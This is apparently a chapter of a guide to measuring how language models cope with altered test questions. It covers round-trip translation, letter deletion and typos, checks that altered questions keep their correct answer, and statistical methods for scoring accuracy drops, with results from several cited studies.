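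Suppose the translator turns an English sentence into one French version with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. It turns these back into the "store" sentence with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1 respectively, so the round returns "store" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. If P also stands for the table of all such round-trip probabilities, multiplying by P n times gives the probabilities after n rounds.

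To measure how soon a chain repeats itself, Geng and colleagues use the first-recurrence time. For a chain of T rounds it is

τ = the smallest t from 1 to T for which sₜ = sⱼ for some earlier j,

and τ = T + 1 if nothing repeats. In the invented chain, τ is 3. The two sentences must match exactly, so a moved comma counts as a new sentence.

A repeated sentence is weaker evidence that the chain has settled when the translator uses sampling than when it translates without randomness, because a sampled chain can repeat a sentence for many rounds and then change it. If a translator returns a given sentence unchanged with probability 0.9, the chance that the sentence survives ten more rounds unchanged is 0.9^10, or 35%.

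Geng and colleagues also prove that another round can never make two starting texts easier to tell apart on average. If "half as many" and "half as many again" both come back as the same sentence, no later round can show which phrase the text started with. A later round may restore the correct wording, but only by luck.

### What happens over 50 iterations

Geng and colleagues took the first sentence of 150 documents from each of three collections: BookSum (book summaries), ScriptBase-alpha (film scripts) and BBC news articles from 2024. They processed the sentences for 50 iterations with Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, all small by current standards. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, drawing only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.

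In most of the experiments, the models reworded an English sentence without translating it. Under greedy decoding, chains usually reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle after a few steps. Qwen alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Sampling produced far more distinct sentences, and some chains never repeated one in 50 iterations. With sampling, Llama expanded the same five-word sentence into one of more than 30 words about background information and a solid foundation, but Qwen stayed in its two-sentence cycle.

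Longer starting sentences generally led to more variety, though not in every collection. For GPT-4o-mini on BookSum, each additional word in the starting sentence was associated with about one more distinct sentence under sampling and a quarter of one under greedy decoding. Alternating between prompts also increased variety but did not prevent repeats. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased whole paragraphs with sampling, it rarely repeated a full paragraph exactly, but individual sentences often recurred, and "I don't think so" appeared in all 50 iterations. A test question of several sentences may therefore seem to keep changing after parts of it have settled, so a tester should also check for repeated sentences.

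Geng and colleagues compared round-trip translation by GPT-4o-mini, with sampling, and by Google Translate over several bridge languages. GPT-4o-mini produced many more distinct sentences, while Google Translate nearly always gave the same output for the same input. Because both the translator and the decoding method changed, the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from sampling. The counts for greedy decoding come from rephrasing, so they are only indirect evidence about a language model that translates greedily.

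Two GPT-4o-mini chains through French show how results can vary. "We begin with a prologue" came back unchanged in every round shown. "Elizabeth reads through Darcy's letter with a mixture of emotions" became "Elizabeth read Darcy's letter with a mix of emotions" in round 1 and stayed that way through round 10. In round 11, the French verb took a more literary past form and "mix" became "mixture", but "mix" had returned by round 19. This chain has a first-recurrence time of 2, even though a new sentence appeared in round 11. The only real change of meaning, from present to past tense, came in round 1.

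The number of distinct sentences is thus a poor measure of how much a text has changed from the original. Google Translate produced fewer variants than GPT-4o-mini in these chains, yet it kept less of the original wording in the experiments of Kopanov and Atanasova. A translator can produce few variants because it makes one large change and then repeats the result, while another can produce many by making small changes indefinitely.

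Wang and colleagues looked for near repeats instead of exact ones. They compared each text with the one two steps earlier and subtracted the average edit distance from 1, so a perfect repeat scores 1. Translation out and back scored 0.87, the highest of the five tasks they tried. Each step was a single translation, so the text from two steps earlier was the previous round's version in the same language. The score therefore shows that successive rounds returned very similar texts, not that the texts followed a cycle of two rounds like the one in the pens example. In their paraphrasing experiments, the repetition persisted when they changed the prompt or the model. These near repeats are compatible with the many new sentences that Geng and colleagues counted under sampling, because a sentence with one changed word is new by their exact test but almost identical by edit distance.

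### How many rounds to run and what to record

Kopanov and Atanasova found that the effect of extra rounds depended on the translator. On the routes through Bulgarian, nearly all the loss of meaning with GPT-4o-mini came in the first round, with a meaning score of 0.639 after one round and 0.640 after ten. Google Translate's results hardly changed after about five rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost another 5 to 10% of its first-round score by round 10, and GPT-5-nano lost 8 to 19%. GPT-4o-mini ran at temperature 0.3 and the other two language models at their default temperatures, which may explain part of the difference. Kopanov and Atanasova advise testers to find out how a translator behaves before choosing the number of rounds.

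One round is the best default for altering test questions, because it already rewords the text and each additional round adds chances for the correct answer to change. A tester who wants more variety will usually do better with another bridge language than with more rounds. Greedy decoding is preferable because it makes the test set easier to reproduce, though the output of hosted models can still vary slightly. If the tester prefers sampling, three or more independent copies of each question will show how much the score varies between samples.

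More rounds make sense when the test is about repeated translation, for instance because a company's documents pass through several translations. A pilot with 20 or 30 questions and ten rounds shows whether the texts settle, alternate or keep drifting. If they settle, the main test can stop at that round. If they alternate, the tester should score every text in the cycle, which for a cycle of two means one odd and one even round. If they keep drifting, the tester should choose the number of rounds to match the real use and report the results after each one. Extra rounds also take time. Ten rounds on six routes with 200 passages took Kopanov and Atanasova five days with GPT-4o-mini, because they sent the requests one at a time.

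The tester should choose which round to score before seeing any answers, since otherwise it is tempting to pick the round with the most striking drop. A record for the pens question might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and correct answer | Question 17; 72 |
| Translator | Name, exact version and date of the requests |
| Prompts | Full wording for each direction |
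| Route | English → French → English, two translations per round |
| Decoding | Greedy; or temperature, other sampling settings and seed |
| Protected parts | Instructions kept clean; numbers compared after return |
| Texts | Clean text, French text and returned English for every round |
| Repeats | Round 3 equals round 1; cycle of two |
| Round used for scoring | Round 1, chosen in advance |
| Failures | Empty outputs, answers in place of translations, repeated requests |

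A bilingual reader can use the bridge-language texts to tell whether an error arose in the translation out or the translation back. These texts are easy to discard, but they can't be recovered later if the translator has changed.

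## Checking the altered questions and scoring the change

A wrong answer to an altered question counts against the model only if the answer in the tester's key is still correct for that question. The tester therefore checks the altered questions before scoring them, then works out whether any fall in accuracy is larger than chance would produce.

### Whether the answer is still the same

If deletion turns 48 into 8 in the pens question, the shop sells 8 pens on Monday, 4 on Tuesday and 12 in all, and nothing in the text looks damaged. The translation slip "half as many again" changes the answer to 120. A scoring program that checks for 72 would mark 12 and 120 wrong, although both are correct answers to the altered questions.

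Deletion can also remove both digits, as in "A shop sells pens on Monday", so that the question has no correct numerical answer. These questions belong in a separate set, where the best reply is that information is missing. A question whose answer has changed can stay in the test with a corrected key, but setting it aside is simpler because the new sum may be easier or harder than the old one.

Setting questions aside at high deletion rates makes the scores harder to compare with those at lower rates. If 180 of 200 questions keep their answer at a rate of 5% and only 60 do at 50%, the two scores cover different questions, and those 60 are probably the ones that deletion happened to damage least. The tester should report how many questions remain at each rate and also compare the rates on the questions that remain at all of them.

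The person checking a question should try to solve the altered version before seeing the original. A reader who already knows that the shop sold "half as many" will recognize "half" in "hf as many" without noticing that someone who hasn't seen the original might not.

### What each check misses

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing protected numbers | 48 coming back as 8 or 84 | "half as many again", a lost "not", swapped names |
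| Word overlap | Text that has lost most of its wording | Small edits that change the answer |
| Embedding similarity | A change of topic | Different facts about the same topic |
| A second language model | Many changed relations between quantities | Misreadings it shares with the tested model; gaps it fills from memory |
| Human readers | Most changes of meaning | Fluent slips on a quick reading; specialist terms they don't know |

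Word overlap can give a higher score to a returned question whose answer has changed than to a harmless rewording. The Sørensen-Dice coefficient is twice the number of neighbouring word pairs that two texts share, divided by the total number of pairs in both. The pens question has 16 such pairs. The version with "half as many again" has 17 and shares 15 with the original, so it scores 30/33, or 0.91. The harmless version, "A store sells 48 pens on Monday and half that number on Tuesday. How many are there altogether?", also has 17 pairs but shares only 9, so it scores 0.55. Any cut-off between the two scores keeps the question with the wrong answer and rejects the harmless one. BLEU has the same weakness, so a tester who uses a BLEU cut-off still needs to audit the questions that pass.

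Embedding similarity avoids some of this trouble. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content, and then measures how closely the two lists agree. Replacing words with synonyms lowers the score only a little. However, two questions about pens sold on Monday and Tuesday will score as similar even if their answers differ.

A second language model, not one of those under test, can solve the altered question or compare it with the original. A correct answer is weaker evidence than it seems that the question is still answerable, because models sometimes answer correctly when the prompt no longer contains enough information. A different answer from the expected one is more useful, because it shows that someone should read the question.

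In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how closely automatic checks agree with human judgments. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 rewrite passages from a social bias test in five ways. Annotators judged 4,452 of the rewrites, which had to follow the instruction, keep the meaning and sound natural. The automatic filter combined grammatical rules, classifiers, similarity scores and a measure of how predictable the text was.

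Of the rewrites that the filter accepted, people approved 93% of those that changed the text into a formal style, 67% of those that substituted synonyms, and 43% of those that switched between active and passive sentences. The filter also rejected 28% of the good active–passive rewrites. The approval rates overstate the risk that a rewrite makes the answer key wrong, because some bad rewrites kept the meaning and only broke the instruction or sounded odd. The annotators also disagreed more often about the active–passive rewrites, so part of the difficulty was deciding what counts as a valid change.

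Chataigner and colleagues kept the original sentence whenever no rewrite passed the filter. This keeps the test the same size but makes a drop in accuracy look smaller. If half the questions keep their original wording and accuracy falls by 10 points on the other half, accuracy on the whole test falls by 5 points.

For a few hundred questions, the most reliable method is to have a program compare the numbers and people read every question. In a larger test, people can read the questions flagged by a program or a second model, plus a random sample of the rest. That sample should not be too small. If a reader finds no changed answers in a sample of 50, the true share could still be as high as about 6%, which is enough to lower the score by 5 points even if the model makes no errors.

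### Ten rounds of translation, scored by four programs

The study by Kopanov and Atanasova, published in a journal of the Lithuanian university Vilnius Tech, shows how differently these automatic scores can rate the same texts. The figures in the previous section came from its 200 passages, which were 200 to 250 words long and covered ten genres, including legal contracts, news, marketing copy and storytelling. Qwen 2.5 wrote half of the passages, and Google's Gemma 3 wrote the other half.

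Google Translate and GPT-4o-mini translated every passage along six routes. Three went through a single language (Bulgarian, Russian or Chinese), and three went through two of those languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-nano used only two routes, one through Bulgarian alone and one through Bulgarian and then Russian. The ten rounds on every route added up to 80,000 separate translations.

After ten rounds, the xCOMET meaning score averaged 0.526 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.222 for Google Translate across all six routes and both sets of passages. COMET-Kiwi, which estimates translation quality without a reference text, gave higher averages of 0.876 and 0.716 because the returned passages still read smoothly. The table shows the other scores for the Qwen passages after ten rounds through Bulgarian. SBERT is an embedding score, and the BLEU column averages the scores of individual passages.

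| Translator | BLEU | SBERT | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.656 | 0.979 | 0.640 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.524 | 0.968 | 0.591 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.431 | 0.956 | 0.559 |
| Google Translate | 0.454 | 0.925 | 0.331 |

Google Translate scored slightly higher than GPT-5-nano on BLEU but far lower on xCOMET. The four translators ranked in the same order on SBERT as on xCOMET, but all of them averaged above 0.92 on SBERT. A tester who accepted everything above 0.9 would have accepted a passage with the average score from any of the four.

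Genre affected scores about as much as the choice of translator did. With GPT-4o-mini and the Qwen passages, marketing copy scored between 0.74 and 0.77 on xCOMET, depending on the route, while storytelling scored between 0.50 and 0.52. News scored lowest with every translator. Kopanov and Atanasova suggest this is because news contains names, dates and factual claims, which translation can easily swap or distort. These comparisons are based on only ten passages per genre from each model.

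They also read 54 returned passages themselves, and the results give less reason to trust xCOMET's score for any single text. One news passage came back from GPT-4o-mini almost word for word but scored 0.012. Haiku's version had one real error, "overestimate" for "underestimate", and got the same score. Google Translate's version, which turned a system regulating the global climate into a "global air-conditioning system", scored −0.014. The low scores came largely from formatting marks and proper nouns. Formatting may also explain part of the gap between the Gemma and Qwen passages, which scored 0.448 and 0.640 respectively on the Bulgarian route with GPT-4o-mini. Most Gemma passages contained headings or italics, and no Qwen passage did.

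Passages with high scores were no safer. Ten of 13 legal passages that scored above 0.72 contained a change with legal consequences. In one that scored 0.895, "harassment" had become "violence". In another that scored 0.817, "affiliates" had become "subsidiaries", which covers fewer companies. A general reader could easily miss the second change, so questions on law or medicine need a checker who knows the subject.

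Kopanov and Atanasova conclude that round-trip translation consistently fails to preserve meaning and should not be used in legal, medical or academic work. Their legal examples support the warning. The average scores are weaker evidence that the method consistently fails, because a faithful passage can score close to zero and the two researchers set the thresholds for "poor" and "very poor" themselves. The ranking of the translators is more reliable, since it agreed with their own reading. Test questions may keep their meaning better than these passages did, because longer passages tended to score lower and most questions are much shorter than 200 words, but the study did not include any test questions.

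### How much damaged text people can restore

Deletion needs a different check, because the text may contain every clue that a solver needs and still be too hard to read. The usual starting point is the redundancy of English, the extent to which its letters are predictable. Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, defined it through entropy H, the average information per letter in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. Redundancy is the share of this that the patterns of the language remove:

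redundancy = 1 − H / 4.7.

Shannon counted patterns of up to eight letters and estimated H at about 2.3 bits, or a redundancy of about 50%. With up to 100 letters of context, he estimated H at around one bit and redundancy at roughly 75%. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) reports a later estimate, based on text compression, of about 1.5 bits, or a redundancy of 68%.

The estimates with long context came from guessing games in which a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time. In one passage, the person was told the correct character after each guess and guessed 89 of 129 characters (69%) correctly. In another, the person kept guessing each character until right, and the first guess was correct for 79 of 102. Mistakes were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables. This suggests that deletion tests that protect first letters leave in place some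 of the letters that are hardest to guess.

A redundancy of 75% does not mean that people can read a text with 75% of its letters missing. Shannon's guessers always had the correct text up to the current point and knew where the next letter belonged. The reader of a text with deletions faces unmarked gaps throughout and has nobody to confirm a guess, but can also use the words after a gap. Shannon found that guessing backwards from later letters worked almost as well as guessing forwards, with 66 correct first guesses in 101 letters against 70.

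Eckler (1982), in *Compression of English Text*, describes an often-cited experiment with real deletion, cited by Shannon, in which six people restored on average 93% of a phrase after half of it was removed. The phrase was "fact is stranger than fiction", shown as "FCTSSTRNGRHNFCTN". Eckler objects that such a well-known phrase is easier to recognise than unfamiliar text, and expects severe difficulties when half of an ordinary text is missing. The deletions also weren't random, since they removed vowels and spaces but kept nearly all the consonants, which carry more information. Wolfram Science's *[Redundancy in] text* also puts the limit of intelligibility at about half the characters, but supports this with an illustration rather than a measured experiment.

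None of this gives a human score for test questions with 20% of their letters deleted at random, so the tester has to measure one by giving people the same questions, clean and damaged, with each person seeing only one version of each. If readers fall from 95% on clean questions to 70% at some deletion rate, a model that falls by a similar amount is about as sensitive to the deletions as people are. If readers fall only to 93%, a model that drops 25 points has a problem that people don't share.

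### Scoring 200 questions

Suppose a model answers 200 questions that have passed these checks, once in their clean form and once altered. It gets 160 of the clean questions right and 150 of the altered ones. The net drop of 10 comes from 22 questions that it got right only in clean form and 12 that it got right only in altered form.

| | Right when altered | Wrong when altered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
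| Right when clean | 138 | 22 | 160 |
| Wrong when clean | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, an absolute drop of 5 percentage points. Dividing this by the clean accuracy gives a relative drop of 5/80, or 6.25%. A flip is a question answered correctly in one version and wrongly in the other. Of the 200 questions, 22 flip from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, so the flip rate is 34/200, or 17%. The 5-point drop therefore greatly understates how unstable the answers are.

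Some testers keep only the questions that the model answered correctly in the clean version. In this example, they would find 138 of 160 still right and report a drop of almost 14 points. This count leaves out the 12 questions that the model got right only after they were altered, so an inconsistent model would show a drop even if the alterations did no harm.

McNemar's exact test asks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. The 138 questions that were right both times and the 28 that were wrong both times cannot help to answer this, so the test uses only the 34 flips. If the alteration made no difference on balance, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12, in either direction, is

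p = 2 × [C(34, 0) + C(34, 1) + … + C(34, 12)] / 2³⁴ ≈ 0.12,

where C(34, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of 34. A split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. By the usual standard of 0.05, the test has not shown that the alteration lowers accuracy, but it hasn't shown that the alteration is harmless either. With 400 questions and the same proportions, 44 losses against 24 gains, p would be about 0.02.

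The same 5-point drop can be much stronger evidence. If the model had lost 10 questions and gained none, the probability of all ten flips going the same way by chance would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002. Readers therefore need the number of losses and gains, as well as the two accuracies, to judge a drop.

### Separating the alteration from other noise

A model that samples its answers can get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. If it answers correctly with probability q, exactly one of two tries will be correct with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 18% for q = 0.9 and 50% for q = 0.5.

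Running the clean questions at least twice, with the same settings as the altered ones, shows how often answers change without any alteration. If two clean runs differ on 30 of 200 questions (15%), a flip rate of 17% on the altered questions is barely above the noise. If the clean runs differ on only 4 questions (2%), noise explains few of the flips. This control is necessary for hosted models even under greedy decoding. When the noise is large, the tester can run every version several times and average the scores for each question.

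Random deletion also adds chance variation to the score, so a deletion test needs several seeds. With three seeds, 200 questions give 600 damaged copies, but these are not independent, because the three copies of a hard question will tend to fail together. Treating them as independent, as McNemar's test on the pooled copies would, makes the result look more certain than it is.

Paired resampling by question, a form of the bootstrap, handles this correctly:

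1. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take all its results together, from every clean run and every seed.
3. Calculate the drop for this new set.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 10,000 times and sort the drops.
5. Report the range that contains the middle 95%.

For the invented test, with one run of each version, the range would be about −1 to 11 points, which includes zero and so agrees with McNemar's test. If a tester treated the clean and altered questions as two unrelated sets instead of pairs, the range would widen to about −3 to 13. When several questions refer to one passage, the tester should draw whole passages rather than single questions, because a damaged passage affects all of its questions.

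Results from Kopanov and Atanasova show how much pairing can help. They resampled 100 passages 10,000 times to estimate ranges for the scores in the table above. The range for xCOMET was 0.607 to 0.673 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.556 to 0.623 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Although these ranges overlap, both models translated the same passages, and a paired test on the difference for each passage found a significant advantage for GPT-4o-mini. The ranges don't include sampling variation between repeated translations, because each translator processed each passage only once per route.

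When a tester compares many deletion rates or many models, about one comparison in 20 will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. Kopanov and Atanasova used the Holm correction for this, and a tester who compares six deletion rates with the clean text can do the same. The smallest of the six p-values has to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, the next smallest below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails.

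### Replies without a readable answer

A scoring program usually looks for an option letter or a final number, and sometimes it finds neither. The model may have asked what a damaged word meant, reached its output limit or put its answer in an unexpected form. Suppose 8 of the 22 lost questions ended this way. Without them, the model answers 152 of 192 clean questions correctly and 150 of 192 altered ones, and the drop shrinks from 5 points to 1. Most of the apparent drop would then come from missing answers rather than wrong ones.

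Replies in which the scoring program finds no answer should count as wrong. Dropping them from the main score would be misleading, because damaged questions may produce more of them and a user who gets no answer has not been helped. The tester should also state how many there were in each version and give the score without them as a second figure. Someone should read a sample of these replies to check whether the program missed an answer, such as "72 pens altogether". If it did, the tester should correct the program and use it to rescore the answers to the clean questions as well as the damaged ones.

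### Comparing two models

Absolute and relative drops can rank two models in opposite orders.

| Model | Clean | Altered | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 11.1% |
| B | 50% | 42% | 8 points | 16% |

Model A's accuracy falls by more percentage points, while model B loses a larger share of its original accuracy. Someone who expects to send a system thousands of badly typed questions will care about the absolute drop, and even more about accuracy on the altered questions, where A is far ahead. The relative drop is more useful for measuring how well a model keeps its ability when questions are altered. It becomes erratic when clean accuracy is low, since a model that goes from 20 correct answers out of 200 to 16 has a relative drop of 20% from a difference of only four questions.

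Guessing complicates the comparison further, because a model that understood nothing would still score about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. A falls from 65 points above that level to 55, a loss of 15%, while B falls from 25 points above it to 17, a loss of 32%. These losses differ by more than the ordinary relative drops do. A table of results should therefore give the clean accuracy, the altered accuracy and the guessing level, so that readers can calculate whichever drop they need.

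To establish that model A is less robust than model B, the tester has to test the difference between their drops directly. A significant drop for A and a non-significant one for B is not enough. If both models answered the same questions, the tester can calculate both drops on each resample and take the difference. The range of these differences shows whether the ranking is likely to hold for other questions of the same kind.

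## How accuracy falls as characters are removed

Scattered typing errors usually lower a language model's accuracy by a few percentage points, but errors in nearly every word can make it answer almost every question wrong. How fast accuracy falls depends on the model, the task, the language, and whether the errors remove letters or only rearrange them. Most experiments mix deletion with other typing errors, so their scores only partly reflect the effect of deletion.

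### Grade-school mathematics with damaged words

In a preprint revised in February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues tested an unusually wide range of damage. They used questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems much like the pens question. They chose 30, 50, 70 or 100% of the eligible words. In each chosen word, they deleted an inner letter, replaced a letter with a nearby or similar-looking character, swapped two neighbouring characters and inserted a random letter. An edited word keeps its length but lacks up to two of its own letters and contains up to two wrong characters. In a separate test, they shuffled all the letters of each chosen word. They did not alter the instructions in either test.

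The table gives accuracy in percent. DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner are two modes of one model, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner works through a problem at length before it answers. The Qwen3 models ran without a thinking mode. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Model | Clean | 30% of words edited | 50% | 70% | 100% | 100% of words shuffled |
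|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 61.4 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 52.8 | 35.9 | 11.9 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 6.9 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 38.7 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 62.0 | 41.4 | 24.7 | 5.5 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 29.5 | 12.2 | 1.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 | 33.1 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 7.1 |

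The models scored similarly on clean questions but very differently on damaged ones. DeepSeek-Reasoner, the strongest model here, lost about 6.5 points for every 10% of words edited up to 30%, and about 10 points per 10% between 70% and 100%. The weaker models collapsed much earlier. DeepSeek-Chat declined almost in a straight line, while Qwen3-30B lost about 15 points per 10% at the start and only 4 at the end, when its accuracy was already low.

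A simple calculation helps to explain the late collapse. Suppose each question has five words that matter, and the model misreads an edited word with probability m, whatever happens to the other words. If the tester edits a share f of the words, the model reads all five correctly with probability

(1 − f × m)⁵.

With m = 0.15 and a clean accuracy of 94.4%, this gives 75% accuracy when the tester edits 30% of words, which matches DeepSeek-Reasoner's score. It then predicts 64%, 54% and 42% for the higher settings, but the actual scores were 61%, 46% and 16%. If we assume two or ten important words instead of five, and adjust m to match the first score, the last prediction changes only to 38% or 43%. So an edited word probably becomes harder to read when its neighbours are damaged too. Zhuo and colleagues similarly suggest that models recover some words from the intact text around them.

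More text around the question did not always help. Zhuo and colleagues retested Qwen3-30B with an irrelevant story about an arcade game before each problem. With 30% of words edited, accuracy rose from 48.2% to between 58 and 61%, depending on the length of the story. With every word shuffled, it fell from 40.7% to about 1%. They describe the model as robust to longer texts under both kinds of damage, which does not fit the second result.

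Some of the damaged problems may be impossible to solve, because the edits can alter number words such as "half" or put a digit inside a word, such as 3 in place of "e". Zhuo and colleagues give no human scores, so it is unclear how much a careful reader's accuracy would also fall.

### Missing letters and scrambled letters

DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90.4% of problems when every eligible word was turned into an anagram, but 16.0% when every eligible word had the four edits. An anagram of "Monday" still contains all six letters, and few other English words use the same letters. After the four edits, the remaining letters may fit several words or none.

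This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of deletion, because the four edits also add wrong characters. Zhuo and colleagues therefore tried each edit on its own. Deletion did the most harm and insertion the least, and no single edit lowered accuracy by more than about 40 points. Insertion keeps all the original letters in place and swapping changes only their order, so the ranking supports the view that losing letters does more harm than reordering them. At the highest setting, deletion alone would remove 11 letters from the pens question, or 14% of its characters.

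A model that handles one kind of damage well may handle the other badly. When 30% of words had the four edits, Llama-3.1-70B scored 62.5% and Qwen3-235B scored 50.3%, but when all words were anagrams, Llama-3.1-70B scored only half as high as Qwen3-235B.

In Korean, swapping letters can hurt accuracy as much as deleting them. Lee and Lee tested four models on their four-option exam questions and averaged the scores over five error rates from 5 to 25%. Dropping final consonants lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.2 points, while swapping letters within a syllable lowered them by 3.3 to 5.8 points, because a swap breaks the syllable block into loose letters. A swap in English is much less disruptive because it only puts ordinary letters slightly out of order.

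Repeating a letter lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.9 points, so adding letters was again the least harmful letter error. Removing spaces lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points, perhaps because the tokenizer recovers some of the missing word boundaries when it divides the text, as Lee and Lee suggest.

### Ordinary typing errors

Most typed messages are much less damaged than the text in the GSM8K experiments. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with MulTypo, their generator of keyboard errors, at rates of 10, 40 and 70 typos per 100 words. About 28% of these typos are deletions, so the lowest rate removes one letter about every 35 words. Even at this rate, the average scores of the instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following requests, fell by 4 to 10% relative to their scores on text without typos. Those averages cover five tasks and up to 12 languages.

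How a program generates errors can matter more than how many it generates. Zhao and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on mathematics problems in four languages with errors from three sources. The keyboard errors came from MulTypo, the Wikipedia errors from the site's edit history, and the random errors from a program that used the same four types of edit as MulTypo but ignored the keyboard layout. The table shows accuracy in percent.

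| Typos per 100 words | Keyboard errors | Wikipedia errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 46.9 |
| 40 | 42.7 | 36.2 | 26.0 |
| 70 | 38.8 | 16.4 | 12.0 |

At the highest rate, the model solved more than three times as many problems with keyboard errors as with random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have seen many realistic typos in their training data. The Wikipedia results are harder to interpret, because that collection also includes edits that replace a word with one that means something different. Some of those edits may have changed the correct answer, which would make the model look worse than it was.

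Uniform random deletion does not follow typing habits, so a model would probably score lower on it than on keyboard errors.

### Differences between tasks

Zhao and colleagues found the largest losses in mathematics. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models fell from about 40% accuracy on clean problems to about 27% at the highest typo rate, a relative drop of a third. On a task of identifying whether one sentence follows from another, the same models' accuracy hardly changed at the lowest rate. Even the OLMo 2 models, whose training text was mostly English, lost less than 10 points on that task at the highest rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos harm multi-step reasoning more than simple classification.

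Guessing may explain part of this difference. A model that only guessed would get about a third of the sentence questions right, since they have three possible answers, but almost none of the mathematics problems. Raw scores therefore make mathematics look more fragile than it is.

The Korean results allow a rough check, because Lee and Lee applied the same deletions to exam questions and to 8,011 mathematics problems without answer options. The next table shows the loss on each, calculated after subtracting 25 points from the exam scores for guessing. All values are percentages, averaged over the five deletion rates.

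| Model | Exam: clean | Exam: final consonants deleted | Loss above guessing | Maths: clean | Maths: final consonants deleted | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 41.9 | 38.9 | 18 | 31.5 | 24.9 | 21 |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 18 | 37.7 | 31.8 | 16 |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5 | 45.6 | 16 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 46.3 | 16 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 22 |

Without the correction, exam scores fall by only 7 to 8%, and mathematics looks about twice as fragile. With it, the average loss is 17% for the exams and 18% for mathematics. The models had to answer immediately in both tests, so typos could still disrupt long written solutions, but a difference in raw accuracy is not enough to show that they do.

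Accuracy also generally fell on harder mathematics as the typo rate rose. Zhao and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American competition for school students. With so few problems, one answer changes the score by 1.7 points, so small differences between conditions mean little.

### Differences between languages

Typos usually did more harm in languages with less training text or a script other than the Latin alphabet. At the lowest typo rate, the Gemma models tested by Zhao and colleagues lost 1.5% of their score on typo-free text in German and 2.8% in French, but 9.4% in Hindi, 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. In English their score rose by 2%. Typos are unlikely to help a model, so differences of about that size are probably noise.

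Zhao and colleagues report that all three families of models were especially robust in English. The Gemma and OLMo results support this, but the Qwen3 models lost 5.6% in English, more than in French (3.3%), German (4.0%) or Russian (4.7%). They lost the most in Bengali (17.5%). Only six of the languages had exam questions, so part of any difference between languages may come from the mix of tasks.

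The translation results show the same pattern. Translation quality fell less when models translated damaged English into other languages than when they translated damaged text in those languages into English. The typos are always in the source text, so the models seem to have more trouble reading damaged Georgian or Armenian than damaged English. A product that serves several languages therefore needs a separate deletion test for each one, because a good result in English is weak evidence of a good result in Bengali.

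### Model size and thinking

Larger models usually do better on damaged text, but the pattern has clear exceptions. In the experiments of Zhuo and colleagues, with 30% of words edited, accuracy rose steadily across six Qwen3 models:

| Qwen3 model | Clean accuracy | 30% of words edited | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 59.0% | 17.2% | 71% |
| 1.7B | 77.4% | 30.1% | 61% |
| 4B | 90.9% | 33.1% | 64% |
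| 8B | 93.2% | 45.9% | 51% |
| 14B | 94.7% | 54.0% | 43% |
| 32B | 95.8% | 62.0% | 35% |

The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 50.3%, less than the 14B model. It uses about 22 billion parameters for each token, which would suggest a score between those of the 14B and 32B models. The researchers ran it through the developer's online service and the smaller models on their own machines, which may have affected the result. With every word shuffled, it was the best of the Qwen3 models run without thinking. The claim by Zhuo and colleagues that larger models are consistently more robust is therefore too strong.

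In Zhao and colleagues' detailed results, larger models were mostly more robust to typos. As model size increased, the relative drop in accuracy at the lowest typo rate shrank from 9.9% to 5.7% and then 3.7% for Gemma, and from 9.5% to 7.9% and then 4.3% for OLMo 2. The three Qwen3 models showed no trend, with drops of 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. These results are consistent with the paper's introduction, which states that size does not guarantee robustness, because the pattern did not hold for Qwen3 and even the largest models lost some accuracy.

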